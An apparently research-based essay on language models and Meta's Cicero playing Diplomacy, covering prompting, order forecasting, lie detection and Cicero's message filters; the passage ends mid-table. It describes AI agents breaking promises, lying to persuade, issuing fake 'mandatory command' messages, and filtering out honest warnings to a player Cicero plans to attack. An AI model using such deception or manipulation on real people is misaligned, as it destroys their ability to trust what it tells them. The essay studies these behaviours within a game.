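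The baseline prompts in Duffy and colleagues' appendix already advise models to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds, and they describe these prompts there as the product of months of optimisation. Yet they also call the baseline a simple set of prompts with minimal instruction, which they used in the benchmark to see how models behave without coaching. If Mistral-Small was given the appendix prompts when it held with 58.9% of its units, it failed to follow a direct instruction. In that case, the later versions worked by repeating the advice more forcefully and adding priorities and examples.

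### Replaying a single turn

Comparing prompts over whole games takes a lot of computation. Luck and the other players' choices also affect each result so much that a small improvement can take many games to detect. Duffy and colleagues therefore also tested prompts on single turns, a method they call Critical State Analysis. They save the position at one point in a game, run that turn 30 to 120 times with each prompt, and compare the orders. This takes about one-eightieth of the text processing needed to play the same number of full games to 1930. An experiment with 120 repetitions costs less than ten dollars.

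Devstral-Small played all seven powers in the tests of order errors, because it made many mistakes and so had the most room to improve. Three changes to the prompt helped.

- Repeating the legal moves in a short list after the longer tactical text, which already contained them, raised the share of orders that succeeded.
- An explanation of support orders with twelve worked examples also raised it. Oddly, it did little for the success of support orders themselves, and most of the gain came from moves.
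- Leaving out the orders from earlier turns produced a clear improvement, because models tended to be influenced by what they had ordered before.

All three changes together worked best. One only repeated information already in the prompt, and another removed information, so part of what looked like poor play was trouble finding the relevant lines in a long text. Past orders may also explain some of the holding, since a model that held last turn would see a record of holds and might copy it.

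Because Devstral-Small played every power, a new prompt also changed how the opponents played, which affects whether a move succeeds. A replayed turn shows only whether orders went through. A move into an empty region of no value counts as a success, and so does one that leaves a home centre open to attack. The increase from three wins to nine came from full games with the aggressive prompts, so it doesn't show how many games the three smaller changes would win.

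### Did the prompts teach strategy?

The aggressive prompts might have taught the models something about Diplomacy, or they might only have made the models hold less. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models may hold because they lacked training data on Diplomacy strategy. Their other results fit a habit of holding at least as well. A model that didn't know how to attack would probably attack badly when pushed, but moves succeeded more often as the models made more of them.

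Duffy's article *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, published by Every, reports that aggressive prompting turned GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in the summer of 2025, from an easily beaten player into a formidable one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did well with the basic prompts. A strong general model has very likely read the rules of Diplomacy and plenty of advice on how to play it. Being told to attack can't have added much to that knowledge, so it probably changed what GPT-5 was trying to do.

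The article is a developer's account that also advertised a tournament in which people would compete by writing prompts. It draws on 20 games per model, with the model playing France against weaker opponents. One reader noted in the comments that aggressive prompts seemed to raise Claude Sonnet 4's average and best scores but also made its results vary far more.

All of these gains are harder to interpret because the opponents were weak. In the main benchmark they were six copies of Devstral-Small, and if they kept the baseline prompts, they probably held with many of their units. A unit that holds never cuts an attacker's support or moves into a centre that the attacker has left empty. Against such players, attacking everywhere is close to the right strategy. The person who wrote the prompt had seen the models play and chose that strategy for them, so in this sense the prompt supplied some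 strategic judgement.

It also taught beginner's tactics, such as sending one unit into a region and supporting it with the others, and asking which centres a turn's orders will capture. The prompts couldn't give the models a sense of when to attack. The third version's claim that holding has a "0% win rate" isn't true, and against good players it would be dangerous. A model that treats every quiet turn as a waste will often leave a home centre open, as Austria did in the earlier example when it trusted Italy. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that their opponents may not represent the full range of strategic play. A useful further test would be to give all seven players the same aggressive prompt, or to play the coached model against a strong program such as Diplodocus, and see how much of the gain remains.

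Removing the illegal orders wouldn't be enough either. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested two small language models on a newly invented strategy game. When they could write any move, 98% of their moves were invalid. When they could choose only from a list of legal moves, they lost every game to a simple rule-based player and most games to a player that chose at random. The researchers had predicted that the restricted models would beat random play.

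One reason may be that the models chose largely by an option's position in the list, and in most of the experiments the last option was always to end the turn. The Diplomacy harness also lists options, so a small model could have the same bias there. The models in this test were smaller than Mistral-Small (one had eight billion parameters), so the result may not apply to larger ones. But it does show that a falling rate of invalid orders is weak evidence of how well a model plays.

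### Models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published rates of invalid Diplomacy orders for models released in 2026, but two studies from that year come close. One of them, *Age of LLM* (2026), had 15 models, including GPT-5.5, play 54 matches of a two-player war game in which each side sees only part of the map. About 58% of the models' illegal actions came from mistaken beliefs about the state of the game. Models with fewer illegal actions tended to win more, but the link was weak. All units are visible in Diplomacy, so mistaken beliefs should cause fewer illegal orders there, but many of the errors in the other 42% could still occur.

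*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested how well models predict the next position in Diplomacy, not how well they play. In one version, the models knew only one player's orders, and in the other they knew everyone's. The second version should be much easier, because the rules determine the result once all the orders are known. Models fine-tuned for the task did improve sharply in that version, with a higher F1 score, which penalises both missed and false changes, and fewer predictions of changes that didn't happen. Prompted models, including GPT-6, showed no comparable gain.

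This suggests that even recent general models have trouble predicting how a set of orders will interact, including which supports get cut and which moves end in a standoff. Players need that skill to write orders that fit together. A model might still choose good orders without being able to predict the whole board, so the result is only indirect evidence about play. A game engine can also do this calculation exactly, and Cicero's planner relies on that. In Duffy and colleagues' harness, the engine rejects invalid orders, but the model can't use it to test a legal set before submitting. A test would at least show when a model's own units were supporting a move that none of them was making.

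## How each kind of agent predicts the other players

A player who can work out the result of any set of orders still has to guess what the other six players will order. Some of the evidence is on the board, where an army next to an undefended supply centre is a threat whatever its owner promises. The rest is in the messages, which may be false. Cicero predicts orders with a trained forecaster and checks the predictions with a planner, while a prompted model has only its general training and the text in its prompt.

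### Forecasting orders from messages

Messages affect Cicero's forecasts through the anchor policy. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that Meta's researchers built this policy by taking a language model they had already trained to write Diplomacy messages and training it further to write orders.

Cicero's network predicts the orders of all seven powers from one player's point of view. If Cicero plays England, the input contains England's conversations with the other six players but not the messages between Austria and Russia. The training examples from human games had the same restriction, so the network learned to predict Austria's orders from what England could have known.

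A network that imitates people learns which orders tend to follow which messages, but not what causes what. Brown and colleagues describe an example from early in a game, in which the network gives a probability of about 94% to England convoying an army to Norway, the natural next step after its opening. Russia, which would much prefer the army to go to Belgium, then thanks England for agreeing to send it there. England has not agreed to this, but the network now gives a probability of 85% to the army going to Belgium.

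The researchers' explanation is that people usually write such thanks only after a real agreement, so the thanks and the order appear together in the training data. Another player could use a false thank-you note to trick an agent that only followed this network into making a move. According to Brown and colleagues, Cicero's planning removes this weakness because the planner also considers whether the move would be good for England.

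### Checking a promise against the speaker's interest

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* explains that Cicero predicts what the sender of a message will do from the anchor policy, which takes the message into account, and from whether the sender would gain by doing something else. Cicero doesn't classify messages as honest or deceptive, and it treats a lie the same way as a later change of mind.

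Suppose Cicero plays Austria in the earlier example, where Bohemia is empty and Italy can either support the Austrian move there, as promised, or take Vienna. Suppose also that the anchor policy put the chance of an Italian attack at 50% before the conversation and 10% after the promise. The planner then applies piKL with Cicero's six anchor strengths, each representing a type of player. The resulting prediction depends on how much Italy would gain by attacking.

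| Change in Italy's expected score if it attacks | Anchor policy's forecast of an attack | Forecast after correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 10% | 4% |
| +0.01 | 10% | 39% |
| +0.10 | 10% | 69% |

In the bottom row, the type of player most attached to habit attacks 13% of the time, while the three types least attached to it attack almost every time. The average over all six types is 69%.

Suppose moving to Bohemia is worth 0.20 to Austria if Italy keeps its promise and 0.06 if Italy takes Vienna, while staying at home is worth 0.14. Moving is then the better choice if the chance of an attack is below about 43%. Cicero would therefore move in the first two cases, though only by a narrow margin in the second, and stay at home in the third. If it had relied on the anchor policy alone, it would have moved in all three.

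Without the promise, the corrected forecast of an attack in the third case would have been 88%. The promise therefore still lowers the corrected forecast by 19 points, compared with 40 points for the anchor policy's forecast.

This calculation keeps Austria's move fixed, whereas the full procedure adjusts both players' policies together.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* illustrates the same behaviour with a real position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England and has just offered to end the fight. The paper compares Cicero's reactions to three possible replies.

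- England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero puts the chance that England withdraws at 85%, pulls its fleet back and starts to move its armies away from the coast.
- England refuses, saying that Cicero has fought it all game and can't be trusted. Cicero puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%, keeps its armies on the coast and sends its fleet against Edinburgh.
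- England agrees to leave the Channel, but only if Cicero also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls back the fleet and keeps its armies on the coast, because the planner finds that giving up those two positions would leave it too vulnerable.

The last reply is friendlier than the second and asks for more than the first. An agent that based its forecast only on the words might have accepted it.

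### How much the conversation helped

The researchers chose those examples to illustrate the method, so they aren't evidence of how often the forecasts were right. The support orders in Cicero's league games give a rough measure of that, because supporting another player's move works only if the supporter knows exactly which move it will be. Brown and colleagues counted the supports between Cicero and other players for which the supported move took place.

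| Orders | Matching supports per game |
|---|---|
| Cicero's final orders | 2.6 |
| Orders Cicero would have given before any messages that turn | 2.1 |
| Orders Diplodocus-High would have given, ignoring messages | 1.6 |
| Other players in the same games | 3.5 |

Cicero's final orders matched other players' orders about a quarter more often than its plans from before the conversation did. Cicero was still less coordinated than the people it played against. Some of the improvement probably came from persuasion rather than prediction, since Cicero's messages could lead a partner to make the move Cicero planned to support.

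A test between programs removes that effect. A version of Cicero that sent no messages but used those it received averaged 13.7% against six programs that imitated human play. A version that also ignored incoming messages averaged 10.8%. The gap suggests that using incoming messages helps even without sending any, but each average is uncertain by more than one point, so the evidence isn't strong.

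### What a prompted model has instead

A prompted model's information about the habits of Diplomacy players comes from its general training data. In the harness by Duffy and colleagues, each model ends a negotiation by rating every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally. None of the prompts printed in the paper's appendix includes a question about what the other powers will order. The reasoning a model writes before its own orders may include such predictions, but the experiments don't score them, so the relationship ratings are the closest thing to a recorded forecast.

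Duffy and colleagues checked how often two powers gave each other the same rating. The ratings matched 60–70% of the time for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek. Other models erred in a consistent direction. GPT-4o gave a lower rating than it received in more than 40% of its relationships, for example calling a power an enemy when that power considered GPT-4o neutral. Llama 4 Maverick gave a higher rating than it received about 40% of the time.

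Match rates of 60–70% need a comparison with chance before they can count as evidence of insight into other players, because models don't use the five steps of the scale equally. If two players each rated the other an enemy 70% of the time and neutral otherwise, regardless of what the other thought, their ratings would still match 58% of the time.

Matching ratings are also weak evidence of what a player will do next. Two powers can call each other allies while one prepares an attack. Kimi-K2's ratings were well matched, but it broke the largest share of its promises among the four models that Duffy and colleagues tested for promise-breaking.

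The ratings diverged most for models that were winning. As a model gained supply centres, it increasingly rated all the others as enemies, while their ratings of it stayed more neutral. Claude Opus 4 was the only model whose ratings of others did not decline as it grew. The weaker players may have been too trusting, since a neutral power with many units is dangerous in a game with one winner, and people commonly unite against a leader. But the leader's low ratings may also reflect its own plans more than its neighbours' intentions.

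### Kimi-K2 against a weaker and a stronger model

Two games played by Kimi-K2 show what can happen when a model acts on another's promise. In the first, Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In the fall of 1906, Kimi-K2 demanded that Italy withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. In return, it offered to send a French army to Tuscany, which borders Rome, and to discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. If Italy refused, it threatened war "with a French boot on your throat".

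Italy met all of Kimi-K2's requests, but Kimi-K2 invaded in the spring of 1908. Its private diary described the army in Tuscany as well placed to threaten Italy and able to move to Rome with support from a fleet.

In the second game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and OpenAI's o3 played Russia. In the fall of 1903, Russia was about to retake Sevastopol, but Turkey could still defend itself. When o3 demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, Kimi-K2 agreed. The next turn, Russia took the city and moved on Ankara. Kimi-K2 kept asking for cooperation while it lost the rest of its position.

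By the fall of 1905, Turkey, played by Kimi-K2, had one supply centre left. Russia proposed that Turkey disband its fleet in Syria in return for an honourable exit and a promise not to bother it in future games. Kimi-K2 accepted, and volunteered what it knew about Italy's plans.

Both losers accepted offers that the other side had good reason to break. A French army in Tuscany was more useful to France for attacking Italy than for guarding a peace. Constantinople borders both of Turkey's other home centres, so handing it over made Russia's next attack easier. A planner like Cicero's would have estimated each neighbour's score from keeping the deal and from breaking it, and would probably have predicted a higher chance of attack as a result. Cicero refused to give up Kiel and Holland in the English example because of the same kind of estimate.

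Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 seems to assess its opponents in some way, dominating weak models and submitting to strong ones, though they say the mechanism is unclear. But Kimi-K2 also had the stronger position in the first game and was under attack in the second. The prompts in the appendix name the powers but not the models behind them, so Kimi-K2 could only have judged an opponent's ability from its messages and moves. Replaying both positions with the opponents swapped, which the harness allows, could show whether the opponent or the position explains the difference in behaviour.

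### Which messages changed a model's ratings

Duffy and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on persuasion. They set up a position in game year 1920 in which all six other powers rated Turkey an "enemy", and told the model playing Turkey to improve those relationships within a single negotiation phase. Mistral-Small played the other six powers. The researchers ran 20 trials for each method of persuasion and repeated the experiment with different models playing Turkey. They counted a success whenever a power raised its rating of Turkey from "enemy" by any amount.

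Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to empathy and fairness, which had little success, though lies succeeded only 11% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 were the most persuasive. In a further condition, messages that posed as a mandatory command changed the ratings more than twice as much as the best method of persuasion.

Players gave no orders between the messages and the new ratings, so the board and Turkey's interests were the same after an apology as before it. A forecast like Cicero's would have limited the apology's effect, but the harness gave Mistral-Small no such check. The experiment measured ratings, not moves, so a listener that upgraded Turkey from enemy to unfriendly may still have attacked it.

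Duffy and colleagues note that they tested only one listener, and other models may be harder or easier to influence. That listener, Mistral-Small, was also among the weakest models in their benchmark, so the result is a poor guide to how a leading model of 2026 would respond.

### Calculating whether an offer is a trap

The value function that Cicero's planner uses to check promises can also warn other players about offers that are too good to be true. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way in a system called CTRL-D. The system first converts a message into a proposal, made up of the orders the sender wants from the recipient and the orders the sender promises to give. Cicero's value function then compares what would happen if the players gave different combinations of orders. The researchers call this comparison counterfactual because most of the combinations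 never take place.

The method calculates three quantities, which one can work out for the Bohemian example with Italy as the possible deceiver. Staying at home is worth 0.14 to Austria whatever Italy does. If Austria moves to Bohemia, Italy scores 0.27 by taking Vienna. Suppose that if Austria stays at home, the same attack fails and Italy scores 0.15.

| Measure | What it compares | In the example |
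|---|---|---|
| Bait | The victim's score from accepting an honest offer, minus its score from keeping its own plan | 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06 |
| Switch | The victim's score from accepting if the sender is honest, minus its score if the sender isn't | 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14 |
| Edge | The deceiver's score if the victim accepts, minus its score if the victim keeps its own plan | 0.27 − 0.15 = 0.12 |

An offer is suspicious when the victim has a strong reason to accept it, would lose a lot if it were false, and would give the sender a real advantage. CTRL-D measures these three factors and passes the numbers, along with a numerical representation of the message's wording, to a small neural network that decides whether the offer is deceptive.

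The researchers trained and tested it on 12 human games in which the players had marked each message as true or false. Peskov and colleagues published this collection in 2020. It contains 17,289 messages, of which 842 are lies, and only 286 of those lies are about moves. The test set had 1,000 messages, including 80 lies.

The comparison was with two methods that used Llama 3.1-8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters. In the first, called direct judgement, Llama received the position, the message and the orders Cicero predicted for the sender, and judged whether the message was deceptive. In the second, Llama compared the promised orders with the predicted ones, and a rule flagged the message if at least as many orders differed as matched. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and *recall* is the share of lies that a method flagged.

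| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with proposals corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Llama, direct judgement | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, comparison of orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |

CTRL-D caught 19 of the 80 lies and raised one false alarm. Llama's direct judgement found more than half of the lies, but only by flagging 45.5% of all messages. Its precision was barely better than the 0.08 expected from random flagging, since 8% of the messages were lies. Llama tended to treat any difference from Cicero's predicted orders as a sign of deception, although a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves.

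The precision of 0.950 is based on only 20 flagged messages, so it could easily be several points lower in a larger test. In the one false alarm, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move and kept its word, although it would have gained in the short term by breaking it. Looking only at incentives isn't enough to identify a player who will keep a promise even when breaking it would be to its advantage.

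Of the 61 missed lies, the method could not detect 41 because they contained no proposal that the software could extract. These were lies of other kinds, such as false excuses or pretended loyalty. Wongkamjan and colleagues write that they aimed to maximise recall, so that players would stop and think about possible lies, but their method rarely gives a warning and is usually right when it does.

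Meta's much larger collection of games has no labels for lies, so human reviewers compared flagged messages with the sender's final orders. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages and was right about 72.7% of those. Llama's comparison of orders flagged 6.6% and was right about 28.2%. Direct judgement flagged 41.3%, too many for the reviewers to check.

The results show that a trained value function helps detect lies about moves. They are weaker evidence about what general models can do, because CTRL-D learned from labelled examples of lies, while the researchers only prompted Llama, an eight-billion-parameter model that was small even for 2025. A leading model might make better use of Cicero's predicted orders, or not need them.

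### Direct tests of forecasts

Nobody appears to have published a test of how accurately general language models forecast each player's orders in full-press Diplomacy. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* has the closest test, in which models predict the next board in no-press games played by humans. When the input includes only one player's orders, the model has to predict what the other six will do. A prediction counts as exactly right only if every unit is in the correct place.

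| Forecaster | Boards exactly right, one player's orders known | Movement phases only | Boards exactly right, all orders known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 7.5% | 1.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 20,000 examples | 20.8% | 1.8% | 65.1% |
| Simple rule: the known orders succeed and nobody else acts | 7.7% | 1.9% | not applicable |

Both models did far better when they knew everyone's orders, so most of the difficulty was in predicting what the other players would do. In movement phases, neither beat the simple rule, but each of the three got perhaps seven to ten boards right out of about 500, so the differences mean little. Fine-tuning helped mainly in the phases for retreating and for adding or removing units, where fewer orders interact. Larger models and longer histories of past turns made little difference.

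A player doesn't need to predict the board exactly. Cicero's planner uses probabilities over a shortlist of moves, and it can choose well without identifying the most likely board. When units were scored one by one, GPT-6-Sol reached 83.3%, compared with 83.0% for the simple rule and 81.5% for assuming that nothing would change. The games had no messages, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can use a conversation to improve its forecast.

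The failure to anticipate other players also affected planning. When the researchers used the models to evaluate a player's plans, the models overestimated how often the plans would succeed, as one would expect from a forecaster that ignores opponents. Kimi-K2 made a similar error when it predicted that giving up Constantinople would bring peace.

Prompted models may predict better when they face a single opponent whose past actions they can track. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that in simulated nuclear crises, the models' forecasts of an opponent's next action were generally accurate but sometimes catastrophically wrong when it mattered most. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate aggression.

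## How Cicero ties its messages to its planned moves

Cicero uses its forecasts to decide what to write as well as what to order. Before each message, its planner picks moves for Cicero and the recipient, which Meta's researchers call the *intent*. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* defines a message's intent as the orders that the sender and the recipient would most likely give, on this turn and the next few, if neither wrote anything more after that message.

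Intents let a small language model discuss a complicated position sensibly. Cicero's developers, posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, explained that the dialogue model no longer had to learn much strategy, or even which moves were legal, because the planner handled both. The dialogue model only had to learn which messages go with which moves.

### Labelling the messages of past games

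To learn to tie its messages to planned moves, Cicero's dialogue model needed examples of messages paired with intents. The 40,408 webDiplomacy games record what people wrote and what they then ordered, but not which moves each message was about, so Meta's researchers had to add an intent to each of the 12.9 million messages automatically.

The simplest way to label messages would be with the orders that the two players gave at the end of the turn, but those orders don't match the messages when a player lies. If France promises to stay out of Burgundy and then moves in, the label would pair a plan to take Burgundy with a promise to leave it alone. From enough of these pairs, the dialogue model would learn to write false promises whenever the planner chose an attack. The final orders also don't match earlier messages when later messages change the plan.

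The researchers therefore trained a second model to write the labels. It predicts players' orders from the board, the past orders and the conversation. To label a message, they gave the model the conversation ending with that message, then added a made-up message from each of the two players reading "I've entered those orders." These make it look as if the players have just agreed, so the model predicts orders that fit the message being labeled.

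In the paper's example, England asks whether France would like the English fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. In the label for this message, the fleet supports a French army holding in Belgium. France replies that the army is going to Holland, and England agrees to support it there. In the label for England's second message, the army moves to Holland with the fleet's support. If the labels had been taken from the final orders, both messages would have been labeled with the move to Holland.

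Brown and colleagues also limited which conversations the labelling model received. It received all of the sender's conversations when predicting the sender's orders, but only the conversation between the two players when predicting the recipient's orders. This was meant to make it predict the recipient's orders as if the recipient were coordinating with nobody else.

The labelling model had a problem of its own, because it also learned from games in which people lied. Nobody had marked the lies in those games, so the researchers estimated them from the complaints that a lie would provoke. They took a dialogue model trained without intents and a list of messages such as "you lied to me last turn". For each turn, they calculated

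lie score = max over pairs (*i*, *j*) of Σ*ₘ* P(*i* sends *m* to *j* | the next turn's position, this turn's messages)

The sum runs over the complaints *m* on the list, and the score is the highest total for any pair of players. The score is high when what happened on the board doesn't match what the players had said. The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores from the labelling model's training data.

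They then checked the labels against 194 messages they had labelled by hand. A label counted as correct if it contained the orders mentioned in the message. For example, the label for "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" had to include the army's move from Munich to Burgundy. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Labelling model | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| General language model trained to predict orders | 77% |
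| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| With the two agreement messages added | 93% |
| Without the 5% of turns that looked most like lies | 97% |

Removing the likely lies corrected about eight of the 194 labels, a small sample for judging how well the lie score works. The test also covers only the orders a message mentions, not the rest of the label.

The finished labelling model labelled every message, including those from turns in which a player seemed to have lied. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, write that the developers trained Cicero on a truthful subset of the data, but Brown and colleagues describe this restriction only for the labelling model. The dialogue model's training data included lies, but a lie does no harm if its label matches what the message promised. If England falsely promised to support France into Holland,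 the label still lists that support as England's move, so the dialogue model learns to write the promise when the support is planned.

One possible weakness is that the labelling model sees all of the sender's conversations. If England told Germany that it planned to attack France, the model might attach that attack to England's friendly message to France, which would teach the dialogue model to hide attacks. The agreement messages should make this rarer, but the reported results for the test of 194 messages don't separate lies from other messages.

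### Choosing both players' moves

In a game, the planner supplies the intent. It first runs piKL, as it does when choosing orders, but adds a prediction from an *imitation intent model* to the shortlists for Cicero and the recipient. This model, trained on the labelled messages, predicts which moves a person would write about next in the same conversation. The planner adds the prediction so that it considers at least one action that suits the conversation.

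Cicero's half of the intent is the action it currently plans to play. The planner chooses a single action so that Cicero's messages and orders follow the same plan. The researchers write that this choice makes Cicero as honest and as easy to coordinate with as possible, but can reveal an attack to its victim. It also makes the dialogue model's task harder, because people rarely announce their attacks honestly, so the model has few examples of what to write to a player Cicero is about to attack.

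The recipient's half of the intent is an action that Cicero proposes. Cicero considers only actions that are reasonably likely under both the planner and the imitation intent model, meaning that each action is at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one. From these, it picks the action with the highest expected score for itself, given its own planned action.

Suppose Cicero plays Austria and plans to move from Vienna into Bohemia, which is empty. It is writing to Italy, which has an army in Tyrolia. In this invented example, three Italian actions are each much more likely than any of the many others.

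| Italy's action | Planner | Imitation intent model | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Munich | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Support Austria into Bohemia | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Withdraw to Venice | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The planner's highest probability is 0.50, so an action needs at least 0.05 under the planner. The imitation intent model's highest is 0.40, so an action needs at least 0.04 under that model. The first two actions meet both thresholds, but withdrawing falls below the planner's. Cicero asks for support into Bohemia because it is better for Austria than the other remaining action.

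An Italian withdrawal would be best for Austria, and the imitation intent model rates it highly because people often ask a neighbour to leave a shared border. But Italy would be giving up a good position for nothing, so the request would probably fail and might annoy Italy. People would rarely suggest the support in this conversation, but the planner predicts that Italy might well agree to it. Together, the two tests let Cicero propose moves that most players wouldn't think of, as long as the dialogue model's training data includes something similar.

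The planner still predicts that Italy is more likely to attack Munich than to support Austria. The intent therefore combines the action Cicero plans to take with the one its message is meant to persuade Italy to take. If no action passes both tests, Cicero uses the most likely action from the imitation intent model.

An intent also covers the turns up to and including the next round of movement. The imitation intent model fills these in, instead of the planner, with what people would probably do after the current turn's moves. The researchers did this to save time and because, they say, nobody can predict the later position well enough for careful planning to matter much.

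### Writing the message

The dialogue model receives the intent along with the board, the earlier orders and all of Cicero's conversations. It also receives a 1-to-5 rating for the sender. In training, this was the writer's real rating. In play, it is always 5, roughly the top fifth of players, so the model imitates their style.

Cicero uses examples to write its opening messages because it has no earlier conversation to continue. Expert players wrote a set of good openings, and Cicero inserts two of them into the message history as if it had already sent them to other players. People compared 121 pairs of messages written with and without these examples and preferred the ones written with examples 73% of the time.

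The paper shows how much the intent changes what Cicero writes. In one position where Cicero played England, the researchers gave the dialogue model three different plans. When the plan was to land an army in Belgium with French and German help, Cicero asked both countries for support. When the plan was to land in Norway and support France into Belgium, it offered France that support.

The third plan was to land in Norway and send a fleet to the Barents Sea, where it would threaten Russia. Cicero mentioned both moves to Germany but asked Russia only whether it would mind an English army in Norway. The message to Russia was consistent with the plan but left out the fleet move, which Russia most needed to know about.

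### Filtering out nonsense

Cicero's dialogue model often produced messages that contradicted earlier ones, described moves that never happened or proposed impossible plans. Since Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, even a low rate of errors could make it lose an ally. Cicero therefore drafts messages and passes them through several filters.

The first filter is a set of 16 classifiers, each trained to tell a real human message from a faulty one. The researchers used several methods to produce faulty messages with different kinds of mistakes.

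- They replaced the name of a power or region with another, such as Picardy for Paris.
- They paired real messages with conversations from which they had deleted one to three messages, to imitate replies that don't follow from anything.
- They blanked out half the words of a message and had a model fill the gaps without seeing the board. Variants of this method concentrated on numbers, because the dialogue model was often off by one or two when counting units, and on negations such as "can't".
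- They had a weak model complete sentences such as "I moved to the English Channel because...", which produced bad explanations.

Cicero rejects a draft if any one of the classifiers rates it as too likely to be nonsense. To set the limits, the researchers used 1,448 messages from development games, of which experts had marked 348 as nonsense. The chosen settings caught 90.2% of the nonsense and flagged 63% of the messages. With 37% of drafts passing, Cicero needs about 2.7 drafts (1/0.37) on average to get one through.

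By those figures, the filter rejects many good messages. It flagged about 915 messages, but only about 314 were nonsense, so it rejected some 600 of the 1,100 sensible ones. Filtering reduced the share of nonsense from 24% to about 6%. Rejecting a good draft does little harm because the model can write another, but sending a nonsensical message can lose an ally's trust.

Brown and colleagues found little sign that this strict filter favoured short, bland messages, which seldom contain mistakes. The median message length fell by 7.3% after filtering, and by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. An alternative filter that rejected messages containing improbable words made messages noticeably shorter.

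The 90.2% probably overstates how well the classifiers work, because the researchers chose their settings using the same messages. On 362 other messages, the classifiers detected 83% of the nonsensical ones, missing about 16 of 96. In live games against people, they rejected 53% of drafts, so Cicero needed about 2.1 drafts for each one that passed.

Simple rules also block exact repetitions, very short messages that might start a run of dull exchanges, and messages containing any of about 100 words and phrases. These include "timezone" and "previous game", because the model tended to invent facts about its personal life and earlier games. Cicero uses a list of insults instead of the usual software for detecting toxic language, which would have flagged "Let's attack France". In a sample of 1,330 drafts from the live games, the rules blocked about 15%, mostly for being too short.

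The filters also miss some contradictions. Meta published a conversation in which Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later wrote that it didn't like that move. Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

### Checking a draft against the plan

The dialogue model sometimes writes a message that contradicts its intent. The *intent correspondence* filter checks for this with the network that predicts orders from conversations. It calculates the probability that Cicero will play its planned action, first from the conversation so far and then with the draft message added. Cicero rejects the draft if it lowers this probability by more than 0.005.

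Suppose Cicero, as Austria, plans to move an army from Trieste into Venice, an Italian home centre, and the network gives that move a probability of 0.20. A draft message promising to stay out of Venice might lower the probability to 0.03, and Cicero would reject it. A draft asking about Turkey might leave the probability at 0.20 and would pass. The filter therefore helps prevent lies about the current turn's moves, although it only measures what a reader of the message would expect.

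Cicero's filter for messages that contradict its plan is rough. The researchers set its rejection threshold using 1,013 messages from five games against people, 20 of which they had found to contradict the plan. The filter caught 13 of those 20 (65%), but also rejected almost 240 of the others (24%). An expert reviewed its decisions in five games of self-play and found that most of the rejected messages didn't clearly contradict the plan, but were bad or vague enough that the conversation was better without them. In the live games, the filter rejected about 19% of drafts.

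Only 2% of these messages, which came from an early version of Cicero, contradicted the plan, so training with intents had already prevented most contradictions.

### Removing messages that would cost points

A message can match the plan and still be a mistake. If Austria tells Italy about its plan to move into Venice, Italy will defend Venice. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who plans to play rock shouldn't say so.

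The *value-based filter* estimates what each draft would do to Cicero's score. Cicero writes eight drafts. For each one, it predicts the recipient's orders as if it had sent that draft, using the anchor policy and piKL. It then calculates the expected score from playing its planned action against those orders. Suppose the eight drafts to Italy have these values:

0.150, 0.149, 0.148, 0.148, 0.147, 0.146, 0.140, 0.121

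The last is the draft that announces the attack. The filter applies only if the highest and lowest values differ by at least 0.007 or by a factor of at least 1.1, because smaller differences are probably errors in the estimates. These values differ by enough, so Cicero drops the three lowest drafts, including the almost harmless one worth 0.146, and picks one of the other five at random. The researchers set the limits so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time.

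Cicero's developers chose to remove only the lowest-value drafts, rather than have Cicero always send the highest-value one, because they wanted to prevent blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. If the value estimates were accurate enough, always sending the highest-value draft would also have favored the most manipulative wording that the dialogue model happened to write.

A request that would be foolish to accept doesn't score well, because piKL corrects the predicted orders, as it does with the false thank-you note from Russia. The estimate also assumes that the recipient can only guess Cicero's planned action from the conversation.

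In 127 situations, Diplomacy experts compared messages the filter had kept with messages it had removed. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, which is better than chance, and the removed message 38% of the time.

The last two filters limit what Cicero can write to a player it is about to attack. The check against the plan tends to remove false reassurance, and the value-based filter tends to remove honest warnings. Most of the drafts that pass both will be vague or about something else.

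### Did the intents improve the messages?

The researchers compared three versions of the dialogue model. The first received only the conversation, the second also received the board and past orders, and the third, which Cicero uses, received the intent as well. They measured *perplexity* on human messages that weren't used in training. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Two expert players also rated one unfiltered message from each model in 126 positions.

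| Dialogue model | Perplexity | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 8.02 | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
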